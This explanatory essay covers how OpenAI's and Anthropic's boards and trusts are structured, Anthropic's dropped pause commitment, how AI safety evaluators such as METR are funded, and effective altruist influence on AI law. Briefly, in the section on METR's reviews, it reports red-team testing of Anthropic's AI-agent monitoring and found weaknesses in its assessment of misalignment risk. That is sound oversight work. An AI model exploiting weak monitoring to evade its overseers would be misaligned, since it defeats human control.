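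The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the affair for OpenAI's new board, similarly concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted within their powers but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, and the new board had an interest in closing the matter. Still, the finding is consistent with Shear's statement, when he became interim CEO, that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

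Accounts differ on how much the loss of trust was about safety. Some critics of the movement argue that the complaints were mostly about safety rules and that both sides soon treated the fight as a vote on effective altruism. That may be how the staff saw it by Monday. But only one of Toner's four main examples, the one about safety processes, directly concerns safety, and all four would alarm a director of an ordinary company.

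The effective altruist explanation fits what happened after the dismissal better than the dismissal itself. According to the employees' letter, the directors told OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever testified that on the Saturday the board discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. He said that Toner was the most favourable to the idea and that he opposed it. The talks ended quickly. Most directors would never consider destroying their company or handing it to a rival, and a strong belief in the dangers of AI might well make someone more willing to do so. But OpenAI's charter had put humanity ahead of investors since 2018, and Anthropic was an obvious company to approach because it employed many former OpenAI staff. Sutskever was also recalling the events two years later, so his account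 may not be exact.

Any control effective altruists had over OpenAI that weekend ended on Tuesday. None of the new board's three members (D'Angelo, the former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers) came from the movement. In October 2025 OpenAI became a public benefit corporation under the non-profit's control, after negotiating an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Fortune (2026) quoted one expert who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement should the structure get in the way of selling shares to the public.

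### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic designed its own answer to the same problem before OpenAI's crisis. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains why the company thought this wasn't enough. The law permits directors to put the public first but doesn't make them accountable to the public. Shareholders in an ordinary public benefit corporation still elect the directors and can replace them.

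The company therefore created a special share, called Class T, and gave it to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The share pays nothing and carries no vote on ordinary shareholder business, but its holder can elect and remove four of the seven directors, a majority of the board. When full, the trust has five trustees, who serve one-year terms, choose their own successors and may not directly hold Anthropic stock. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, explains that the trust would gain its power over time, so it could fill fewer board seats at first.

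Anthropic also let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority rose as the trust gained power. Anthropic calls this a failsafe in case the experiment goes wrong. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post from the monitoring project AI Lab Watch, objected that the company had published neither the trust agreement nor the details of the shareholders' power. If shareholders can abolish the trust when it does something they dislike, it can only do what they will tolerate.

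Some of this secrecy lasted until the company prepared to sell shares to the public. On 7 October 2026 the LessWrong user loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found that the trust agreement was still private, as was a voting agreement that might require the trust to choose directors in a particular way. The company's charter did not let other shareholders override the trust, so loops concluded that any mechanism for dissolving the trust must be in the private agreement.

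### Who the trustees are

Four trustees were serving at the time of the October 2026 filing, and one seat was empty, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. He was a managing director of GiveWell and has spoken at several EA conferences.
- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and once advised Senator John McCain. Open Philanthropy has funded some of the think tank's work on AI.
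- Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014 and joined the trust in June 2026.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who sits on a group of scientists that advises the government on national security, joined in October 2026.

Only Shah has a strong personal link to effective altruism. A college professor who posts online as spokeydoke notes that Bernanke endorsed Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's recent book, which warns that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The endorsement suggests that Bernanke takes the danger seriously, but not that he is connected to the movement.

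The trust's membership used to be very different. Its first five trustees in 2023 included Shah; Paul Christiano, a former adviser to Open Philanthropy; Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism; and Kanika Bahl, whose charity, Evidence Action, has long received money through GiveWell. In early 2025 only Shah, Robinson and Bahl remained, so people with close ties to effective altruism held every filled seat and had their best chance to run Anthropic through its board.

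As trustees, effective altruists had the power to fill seats on Anthropic's board, and they elected Jay Kreps, the chief executive of a data-software company, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Neither came from the movement. Later trustees added Chris Liddell, who had worked in Trump's first White House, and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. The trustees may have chosen these people because they would be independent and competent, or because Anthropic's leaders wanted them.

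Trustees choose their successors, so the original group could have kept the trust within the movement. They brought in Fontaine in 2025 and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's Supreme Court, in early 2026. Shah's explanation of Cuéllar's appointment, which Anthropic published, stressed law, governance and international affairs. Cuéllar had left by October. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the trust now looks to him like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, which he means partly as a criticism.

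### What the founders' share changed

Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a second special share, Class F, held by a company that the seven co-founders own. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose.

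The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each but together can never have more than 49.9% of the vote. Each founder also owns about 240 million of these. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund, so the company has roughly 17 billion shares. The founders own about a tenth of them. If they give away 80% of their stock, as they have pledged, they will own about 2% of the company and keep 50.1% of the vote. Most of Amazon's and Google's shares carry no vote.

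The founders vote their special share as a group, so any four of the seven can direct it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If no majority agrees, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's votes. The founders' share expires when fewer than three founders have remained at the company for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

| Decision | Who decides |
|---|---|
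| Electing four of the seven directors | The trust |
| Electing the other directors | The founders' share |
| Releasing a model, prices, daily management | The executives, under the board |
| Dismissing the chief executive | The board |
| Merging with or selling to another company | The board proposes, and the founders' share can defeat it |
| Overruling the trust | The founders together with the employees, according to Mowshowitz |

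Press accounts have sometimes made the trust sound stronger than it is. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can stop the company's decisions. The trust can do this only through the directors it elects. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that Anthropic expressly denies in the filing that the trust has any authority over daily management or strategy. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trustees can't dismiss Dario Amodei themselves.

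The founders can't simply outvote the trust either. Their 50.1% applies to general shareholder votes, while the trust alone elects its directors, so it makes little sense to add or compare the two powers. The founders' share mainly protects them from outside investors. Before the filing, a supermajority of investors could have ended the trust, which was its main weakness according to the Harvard Law School paper discussed by Fortune. The founders now have the largest say in shareholder votes, and Mowshowitz concludes that they need the employees' support to overrule the trustees. Anthropic issues employees other than the founders Class E shares, which carry votes only on a few protected matters.

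### A dispute over a release

Anthropic's trustees can't forbid the release of a new model, even if they all believe it could help someone make a biological weapon. They can advise the company against the release and appeal to the directors they elected. According to loops, the company must also notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to somebody else. But an ordinary release might not count as a transfer, because customers who use Claude through an API never receive its weights.

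If all four of the trust's directors oppose the release, the board can stop it by four votes to three. The founders can't use their 50.1% to override the board, because shareholders don't vote on model releases.

In October 2026, however, the trust had filled only three of its four seats, because Kreps had resigned in May and the trustees hadn't replaced him. The vacancy left the trust without a majority, and the board would have split three against three. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so Amodei could have released the model.

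If the trust has filled all four of its seats, but one of the directors it elected sides with the executives, the release goes ahead by four votes to three. The trustees can then remove that director, elect another and ask for a second vote. The company can still withdraw the model because it runs the model on its own servers. But the trustees can't tell any director how to vote, and every director has a legal duty to weigh the shareholders' interests as well as the public's.

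The most serious conflict would be one in which the founders refused to give way. The trust's directors could dismiss Amodei, as OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, but if the employees sided with the founders, the two groups could then vote to overrule the trust. OpenAI's employees had no such vote in 2023 and won by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees could do both, and many of them own shares that would lose value in a long fight. The trust would have its best chance if much of the staff agreed with it.

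The founders could also vote down a merger with a rival if the trust's directors wanted one, as OpenAI's directors briefly considered doing. If one founder left and the others split three against three, the public's votes would decide.

The balance of power shifts towards the trust once most of the founders have left. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board will then divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a quick takeover harder. For now, the founders keep a large role even in choosing directors. The trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so its nominating committee doesn't have to be independent, and Daniela Amodei sits on it.

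### The promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause training more powerful models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. It removed that promise in February 2026. Karnofsky led the work on the new version of the policy.

Anthropic defended the change by arguing that if one careful company stopped while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also said that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had done less than it hoped, and that no company could meet the strictest security standards alone. Kaplan told Time magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy replaced the promise with regular public reports on risk and a list of safety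 goals. According to Time, Anthropic would consider delaying development if it both led the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

The argument about competitors is reasonable if Anthropic's model adds little to the danger from other companies' models. It is weaker if Anthropic's model is the dangerous one, because stopping would then remove the danger directly. Every company can also make the same argument, and if all of them do, nobody stops first. Under the new condition, a company that is behind never has to pause, and a leading company can usually point to a rival close enough to make its lead look doubtful. A binding promise was valuable because it applied even when stopping would hurt the company.

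In 2025 OpenAI had also reserved the right to loosen its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable ones, and Google DeepMind had said that some of its measures would do much less good unless other companies adopted them too. Anthropic attracted more criticism because it had promised more. The competitive argument has looked weaker since September 2026, when OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for eleven days and remained one of the leading companies. But that was a short pause in response to a particular incident, whereas Anthropic's old policy could have required it to stop for as long as its safeguards fell short.

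The change is some evidence against the theory that effective altruists control Anthropic in order to slow AI down, since one of the movement's founders drafted the new version and it bound the company less. It also gives people who hoped the trust would hold the company to its promises a reason for doubt. Earlier versions of the policy required the board to consult the trust before changing it. The trust's directors could have blocked the change if they had a majority and were willing to use it, and no trustee is publicly known to have objected.

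Karnofsky may sincerely have thought the old promise was a mistake, since many effective altruists accept that a pause by one company achieves little. But his stake in the company also gave him a reason to reach that conclusion, so we can't tell from the decision whether his beliefs or his stake mattered.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement titled "MisAnthropic". It called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and urged people to reject what it described as an attempt to accumulate power in the name of the greater good. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the signatories included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow and the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, along with both supporters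 and opponents of faster AI development.

The statement makes three main charges against Anthropic. The first is that the company is racing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, after warning that this could be dangerous. Anthropic told investors about a "virtuous cycle" in which each Claude model helps build the next, and in September Claude accounted for more than 90% of the company's code contributions. The second charge is that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The third is that it worked to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting regulation.

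Some of the people behind the statement have interests of their own. Hendrycks, the center's director, has advised Anthropic's rival xAI, and the signatory Igor Babuschkin co-founded it. But Hart, Glashow and Pearl have no obvious stake in a rival, and anyone can check the first two charges against Anthropic's own documents. Whether those charges make Anthropic "unsafe" depends on the comparison, because a company can be more careful than its competitors and still be doing something too dangerous for anyone to do.

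Mowshowitz reads the prospectus much as the signatories do. He concludes that self-improvement is the core of the business plan, that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it, and that the company will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal business. Anthropic warned investors that its public purpose might lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities, but this is weak evidence that it will, because companies warn investors about many things that never happen.

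Caution can also be good for business. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, analysts suggest that the two companies' warnings helped them look like careful leaders just as they needed money from investors. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. That is true, but it doesn't show that the warnings harmed the company.

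Mint's account of the November statement quotes no reply from Anthropic. Amodei had answered many of the same charges in October, after Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, asked in effect what kind of company Anthropic was. Calvin had listed the dropped promise, Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power, its heavy spending on automating AI research, and a remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied by listing decisions that had lost the company money or influence. He cited its support for California's AI safety law and for limits on chip exports, its strict filtering of biological questions, its delay in releasing the Mythos model, its refusal of some military terms, its ban on sales to Chinese-owned companies, and the shares it put in its Public Benefit Fund.

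Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the company, accepts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that these decisions were expensive, though he thinks outside circumstances forced some of them. At the first public price of $83 a share, the fund alone holds about $70 billion. These decisions are strong evidence that Anthropic's leaders are not simply maximising profit, but weaker evidence on Calvin's point. A company can give away 5% of its shares, turn down customers and delay a release and still be among the leaders in AI. Keeping its promise to stop training could have lost Anthropic that position, and it withdrew that promise.

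## Can groups paid for with AI wealth hold AI companies to account?

Anthropic has withdrawn its promise to stop training, and its trustees can't forbid a release, so much of the pressure to be careful has to come from outside the company. Independent evaluators test AI models or review companies' safety claims. Many are non-profits that depend on donations, and the staff of the companies they check are becoming some of the richest donors in the world.

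### The founders' pledges

In January 2026 all seven of Anthropic's founders pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Soon afterwards, Transformer estimated what the pledges might be worth, based on investors' $380 billion valuation of the company and Forbes's estimate that each founder owned about 1.8% of it. Each stake was then worth about $6.8 billion, so each founder would give away just under $5.5 billion. Together they would give about $38 billion, nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had given away in its history.

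Anthropic's shares have since begun trading at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. If each founder owned 1.8% of the company, as a magazine estimated, the pledges would now be worth about $151 billion. But the founders' disclosed holdings of roughly 240 million shares each are nearer 1.4%, and 80% of all seven holdings is worth about $112 billion at the initial price of $83. The lower figure is better because it uses the disclosed holdings. In August, Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026), which is hostile to the movement, predicted that the AI companies' share sales would together free well over $100 billion for charity, an amount Anthropic's founders alone could now supply.

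No law obliges the founders to keep their pledges, and they haven't named any recipients. David Callahan, who founded the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that the very rich often give little at first, but he expects Anthropic's people to follow through eventually. Gifts already made are better evidence than pledges. If Dario Amodei gave all 4.6 million donor-advised shares he can vote, he has given a little more than 2% of what his pledge requires, though he may have given in other ways too.

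### One big funder and a wandering number

Until that money arrives, Coefficient Giving is probably the largest funder of AI safety. In June 2026 a report circulated that it had given $336 million to the groups that evaluate AI companies. The figure came from the newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, which instead describes the money as funding for AI safety research. Later, the article gives $336 million as the total Coefficient Giving has given to all causes since 2011. It also describes the founders' pledges, then worth $37.8 billion, as "roughly seven times that", when they were more than a hundred times that.

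*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a 2023 forum post updated in January 2025, used the grants database of Open Philanthropy, as it was then called, to count about $336 million for AI safety since 2017, or 12% of the $2.8 billion for all causes. Evaluators received only part of the safety money, which also paid for university research, training and people changing careers, and probably includes the $30 million that went to OpenAI itself.

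The figure is also out of date. In 2025, Coefficient Giving granted nearly $490 million for long-term and existential risk, most of it for AI safety, according to Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026). It probably spent more on AI safety that year than in all the years the forum post covered combined.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts Coefficient Giving's share of all tracked AI safety funding at 30 to 40%. By the forum post's estimates, Open Philanthropy spent $46 million in 2023, or 37% of a total of about $125 million that includes AI companies' spending on their own safety teams. Without the companies' spending, its share was about half. The grantmaker has acknowledged that it holds a large share of the field's philanthropic money, and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots.

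Some groups depend on this funding far more than average. Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures how fast AI is advancing, publishes every donation of $70,000 or more. Coefficient Giving has supplied about $48 million of the $50 million listed in Epoch AI's *Funders*, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The Center for AI Safety received nearly half of its operating revenue from Open Philanthropy between 2022 and 2023.

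Redwood Research, which studies ways of controlling AI systems, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* cites this drop as a sign that such groups are fragile. The drop may be less alarming than it looks, because Open Philanthropy often paid several years of funding at once, and Redwood kept working on its savings. But a group in that position still needs its main funder to renew its support within a few years.

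### What the groups will accept

Evaluators and safety groups have very different rules about money from the companies. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, tests advanced models and reviews companies' reports about the models' dangers. Apollo Research tests models for deception, among other things, and SaferAI grades companies on their safety practices. FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, do research. The table draws on the groups' own statements, including Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). For groups without a published policy, it draws on Transformer and *Who Funds the Watchdogs*.

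| Group | Rule on money from AI companies and their staff |
|---|---|
| METR | Takes no money from AI companies or from employees of frontier developers, but uses free access to models |
| Epoch AI | Takes paid work from AI companies, lists the larger contracts and requires editorial independence; invests part of its funds in AI and chip stocks |
| Apollo Research | Charges companies the market rate, never makes its fee depend on the result, and keeps staff with a financial interest off the job |
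| Center for AI Safety, FAR AI, MIRI | No published policy on donations from developers' staff, as of March 2026 |
| SaferAI | No published policy on disclosing conflicts of interest, as of June 2026 |

METR and Apollo take opposite approaches to funding. METR avoids the companies' money and so depends on donors, while Apollo treats evaluation as a paid service, like accountancy, and depends on clients. Apollo's rule against fees that depend on the outcome protects the independence of each evaluation, but a client who dislikes the result can still hire another evaluator next time. Epoch's shares would be a serious problem if it certified models as safe. They matter less because it mainly publishes measurements, though a forecast of fast progress can also move share prices.

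METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, provided that they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR now cannot accept any donation that an employee of a frontier AI company makes or directs.

This still leaves out investors. METR's supporters include individuals from Jane Street, the trading firm that bought some of FTX's Anthropic shares. METR also receives money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round. METR's list of supporters gives no amounts, so outsiders can't tell how much of its funding comes from these donors. Their share is probably small, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026 and thanks many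 other foundations.

### Dependence

Donors can shape a field by choosing which groups to fund, without giving orders. If Anthropic's founders gave 1% of their pledges to AI safety, that would be about $1.1 billion, more than twice what Coefficient Giving spent on long-term risk in 2025. If they gave it to groups that help companies build AI more carefully and nothing to groups that want the companies to stop, the first groups would soon have most of the staff, conferences and press officers, even if nobody changed any findings.

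Transformer expects evaluation and alignment research to be well funded, and campaigners such as PauseAI and pessimists such as MIRI to receive little. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy, has favoured approaches that help companies reduce risk without slowing down. He has also pointed out that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations to the non-profits that might review the company. The policy requires reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that they hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it for money. If such rules cover only the company's own payments, a non-profit could meet them and still get most of its budget from Anthropic's employees.

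After Coefficient Giving declined a request for $1 million from Coordinal Research, a small AI safety project, its founder wrote that the field has "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". Rejected applicants often complain about funders, and the project may not have deserved the money. But if the field had several large funders, the founder could have applied to the others.

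Evaluators also depend on companies for access. METR can refuse Anthropic's money, but it can't test an unreleased model without Anthropic's permission, and METR has acknowledged that companies have no legal duty to give it. An evaluator that publishes something embarrassing risks losing the information it needs to make informed judgements. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. This should improve METR's judgements, but it also means METR would lose more if Anthropic withdrew access.

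### A shared outlook

An evaluator with no financial ties to a company may still think too much like the people who run it. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined how this could happen in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (First Monday, 2024), a study of the field's online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. An epistemic culture is a group's shared way of deciding what counts as knowledge. They argue that ideas from effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk are foundational to AI safety, and that building the community and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A student might discover the subject on a forum, get career advice there, win a prize judged by people from the forum, and later decide which newcomers get grants. Members of the community have since spread through technology companies, universities and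 policy organisations.

This explains how an idea can become widely accepted even when its supporters rarely encounter people who reject it, but it doesn't show that the idea is wrong. Physicists also train and judge one another, but experiments regularly prove them wrong. Nobody can run an experiment on whether AI will cause a catastrophe in ten years, so people who work on the question rely more on the opinions of colleagues they respect.

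METR has connections to Anthropic and effective altruism. Blaze Media's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a partisan attack, points out that METR grew out of an organisation led by Paul Christiano, Amodei's former housemate, and that Barnes had ties to effective altruism as a student. Ajeya Cotra, who used to work at Open Philanthropy, is now on METR's technical staff. The article concludes that METR isn't independent and that its "globalist roots" threaten ordinary Americans, but it gives no example of these connections distorting a METR finding.

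A critic who predicts that shared beliefs will bias evaluators has to say which belief would cause the bias. If evaluators and companies both think that advanced AI could be catastrophic, the evaluators will probably look harder for danger than an ordinary consultant would. If both also think that a careful company should be at the front of the race, evaluators may be slow to conclude that the company should stop. Williams (2026) presses a similar point in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, arguing that the movement has become too close to the companies and too open to handing the future to AI, and that humanists should take the lead. But some of Anthropic's fiercest opponents are effective altruists, so the movement as a whole hasn't lost the will to object. Williams's worry applies better to people whose work requires good relations with the companies.

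A shared outlook also affects what evaluators study. METR describes its purpose as finding out whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI. It could succeed at this without noticing that a model was treating job applicants unfairly, so society needs evaluators with different concerns to find such problems.

### What METR told the public about Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic is the best available test of both worries, since people at the two organizations share friends and an outlook. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. A joint team from METR and Redwood did the same at OpenAI in October, with a similar result. In May METR (2026) concluded that the section on AI systems automating AI research in Anthropic's February risk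 report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR then published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report.

The harshest judgement came on 20 October 2026 from Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic's August report had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. The reviewers' best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards would prevent it. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

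They agreed that the risk was low because the model's abilities were limited. Good safeguards might still work on next year's model, but limited ability will no longer be a reason for low risk once somebody builds a more capable one. Anyone who quotes only the verdict of low risk therefore leaves out the reason for it, which is more important.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing. METR made only minor changes after the company commented and kept its conclusions. The review's content and release suggest that METR wasn't captive to Anthropic and that Anthropic wasn't determined to silence it. The review was fairly light, though, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report.

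METR had much more access for the two documents it published on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. This time Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

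METR was allowed to disclose the cuts and to describe, in general terms, what was missing. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk that worried METR. The argument is reasonable, but a company with something to hide would also make it. When outsiders can't see the evidence, they have to trust the evaluator, so its donors and friendships matter more than they would if anyone could repeat the work.

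Other groups funded by people connected to Anthropic have criticised the company too. Tallinn is SaferAI's main funder, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board and comments on its rating method. SaferAI has nonetheless lowered Anthropic's score three times, from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7. Anthropic still ranked first in SaferAI's July 2025 ratings, with 35 points out of 100. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has campaigned for a pause, also put it first that month, with a C+, according to Semafor's *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025). The two groups used different methods but agreed on the order, which is some evidence that the ranking wasn't a favour. The Center for AI Safety, which once relied heavily on Open Philanthropy, organised the November statement calling Anthropic unsafe.

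These cases are strong evidence against the idea that donors or friends can keep critics quiet. They are weaker evidence against the worry about which groups get funded, because a group that never received a grant leaves no reviews to examine. Criticism of a company's arguments also harms the company less than a finding that a model is too dangerous to release. METR didn't reach such a finding in October or November, and it may have been right not to. The real test will be how the evaluator, its donors and the company behave when the evidence supports such a finding.

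### Does most of the money go to global health?

Defenders of effective altruism reply that critics exaggerate this, because most of the movement's money goes to global health. Global health does get the largest share of Giving What We Can members' donations, and AI safety received 12% of Coefficient Giving's earlier spending. But by Jacobin's figures, 58% of the roughly $840 million Coefficient Giving spent in 2025 went to long-term and existential risk, and about 18% went to global health and development. That total excludes GiveWell's other donors, so the movement as a whole may still give more to health.

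Jacob Davis's Jacobin article uses these figures to argue that effective altruism has become a way of supporting its own members through conferences, think tanks and fellowships. Davis adds that AI safety fails the movement's own tests, since nobody has a convincing technical plan for it and a field that includes a $1.5 trillion company can hardly be neglected. The point about neglect is weak, because that valuation reflects the profits investors expect from Anthropic, and very little of their money will go to checking its safety claims. Davis makes a stronger point that much safety research also makes AI more capable, so a grant meant to restrain the industry can end up helping it.

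Even if most of the pledged money goes to global health, that doesn't settle much about accountability. Suppose the founders gave 90% of their pledges to bednets and vaccines, which would save an enormous number of lives. The remaining 10% would be about $11 billion, more than thirty times the $336 million that caused alarm in June. Evaluators would still depend on Anthropic's wealth, and the source of their budgets matters to them however small a share of the donations they receive. Some of the money will also go to political candidates, who can change the rules for everyone.

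### Rules from medicine and accountancy

Other industries also have experts who take money from the companies they judge. A 2010 American law requires makers of drugs and medical devices to report their payments to doctors and teaching hospitals, and the government publishes the reports. A similar register for AI could list gifts to evaluators and safety groups from developers, their employees and their large investors. It would have to include gifts made through donor-advised funds, which can keep a donor's name private. Readers could then see that an early investor in Anthropic funds a group that grades it, which they now have to learn from newsletters, some of which get the figures wrong.

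Financial auditors face stricter rules. After the accounting fraud at Enron, an energy company, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Independent directors, rather than executives, must now choose a listed company's auditor. The auditor can't sell the client most kinds of consulting, and the partner in charge has to rotate off after five years. Auditors who work on the account, and their close families, can't own the client's shares. If AI evaluators followed these rules, Epoch would have to sell its AI stocks before it could certify a model. Anthropic's independent directors would choose METR or its replacement, and would have to change the lead reviewer periodically. That might also reduce the influence of old friendships.

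Neither set of rules would deal with a shared outlook, since accountants don't need to disagree about accounting. Anthropic has added some variety by also engaging SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Disclosure wouldn't solve the access problem either. A listed company has to show an auditor its books and can't properly file its annual accounts without the auditor's opinion, whereas an AI company can turn METR away or release a model that METR thinks is dangerous. An evaluator with a legal right of access, funded by taxes or a levy on all developers, wouldn't depend on donors or clients for money. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests models with public money, but it still relies on companies for access, and its budget depends on the government of the day.

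## How do effective altruists and their opponents shape AI law?

Only a legislature can give outside evaluators a legal right to inspect AI models. Effective altruists and technology investors both try to influence the people who write such laws by paying for staff, advising officials, drafting bills and helping candidates win elections. These activities leave records of who took part, but proving influence also requires finding a change in the text of a law and showing that these people caused it.

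### Fellows in Congress

Few congressional staff understand AI, and outside groups can supply offices with people who do. Politico described the best-known case in October 2023, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) effectively created in 2022, was paying more than a dozen fellows to work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay for government staff, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also does so.

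The three senators who led on AI for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Richard Blumenthal, who wanted companies to need a licence to work on advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called the arrangement a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that it didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term risks or choose their offices. But Open Philanthropy had written in 2022 that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also valued ideological diversity.

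The fellows clearly had access, and Open Philanthropy expected them to help draft legislation. But Blumenthal's licensing plan never became law, and Congress has still not regulated advanced AI, so there is no final text to examine. Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow had worked on the plan.

Critics such as Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried more that talk of extinction would keep Congress from dealing with bias, misinformation and privacy. This is harder to test, because there is no draft to examine if Congress never wrote a law. Congress had already failed for years to pass a general privacy law before Horizon existed, so the fellows can't be the main reason for that failure.

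### RAND and Biden's executive order

The RAND Corporation is a large think tank that has advised the American government since the 1940s. In spring 2023 Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million to study the risks of advanced AI and $10 million to study biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, was prominent in effective altruism and had worked in the Biden White House. That September he became one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which he left in December.

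On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Developers had to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and to share the results of their safety tests. The order also promoted the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which someone could use to build a pathogen. That December, Politico reported that the think tank RAND had played a key part in drafting the order and had recommended measures like these, citing a recording of an internal RAND meeting.

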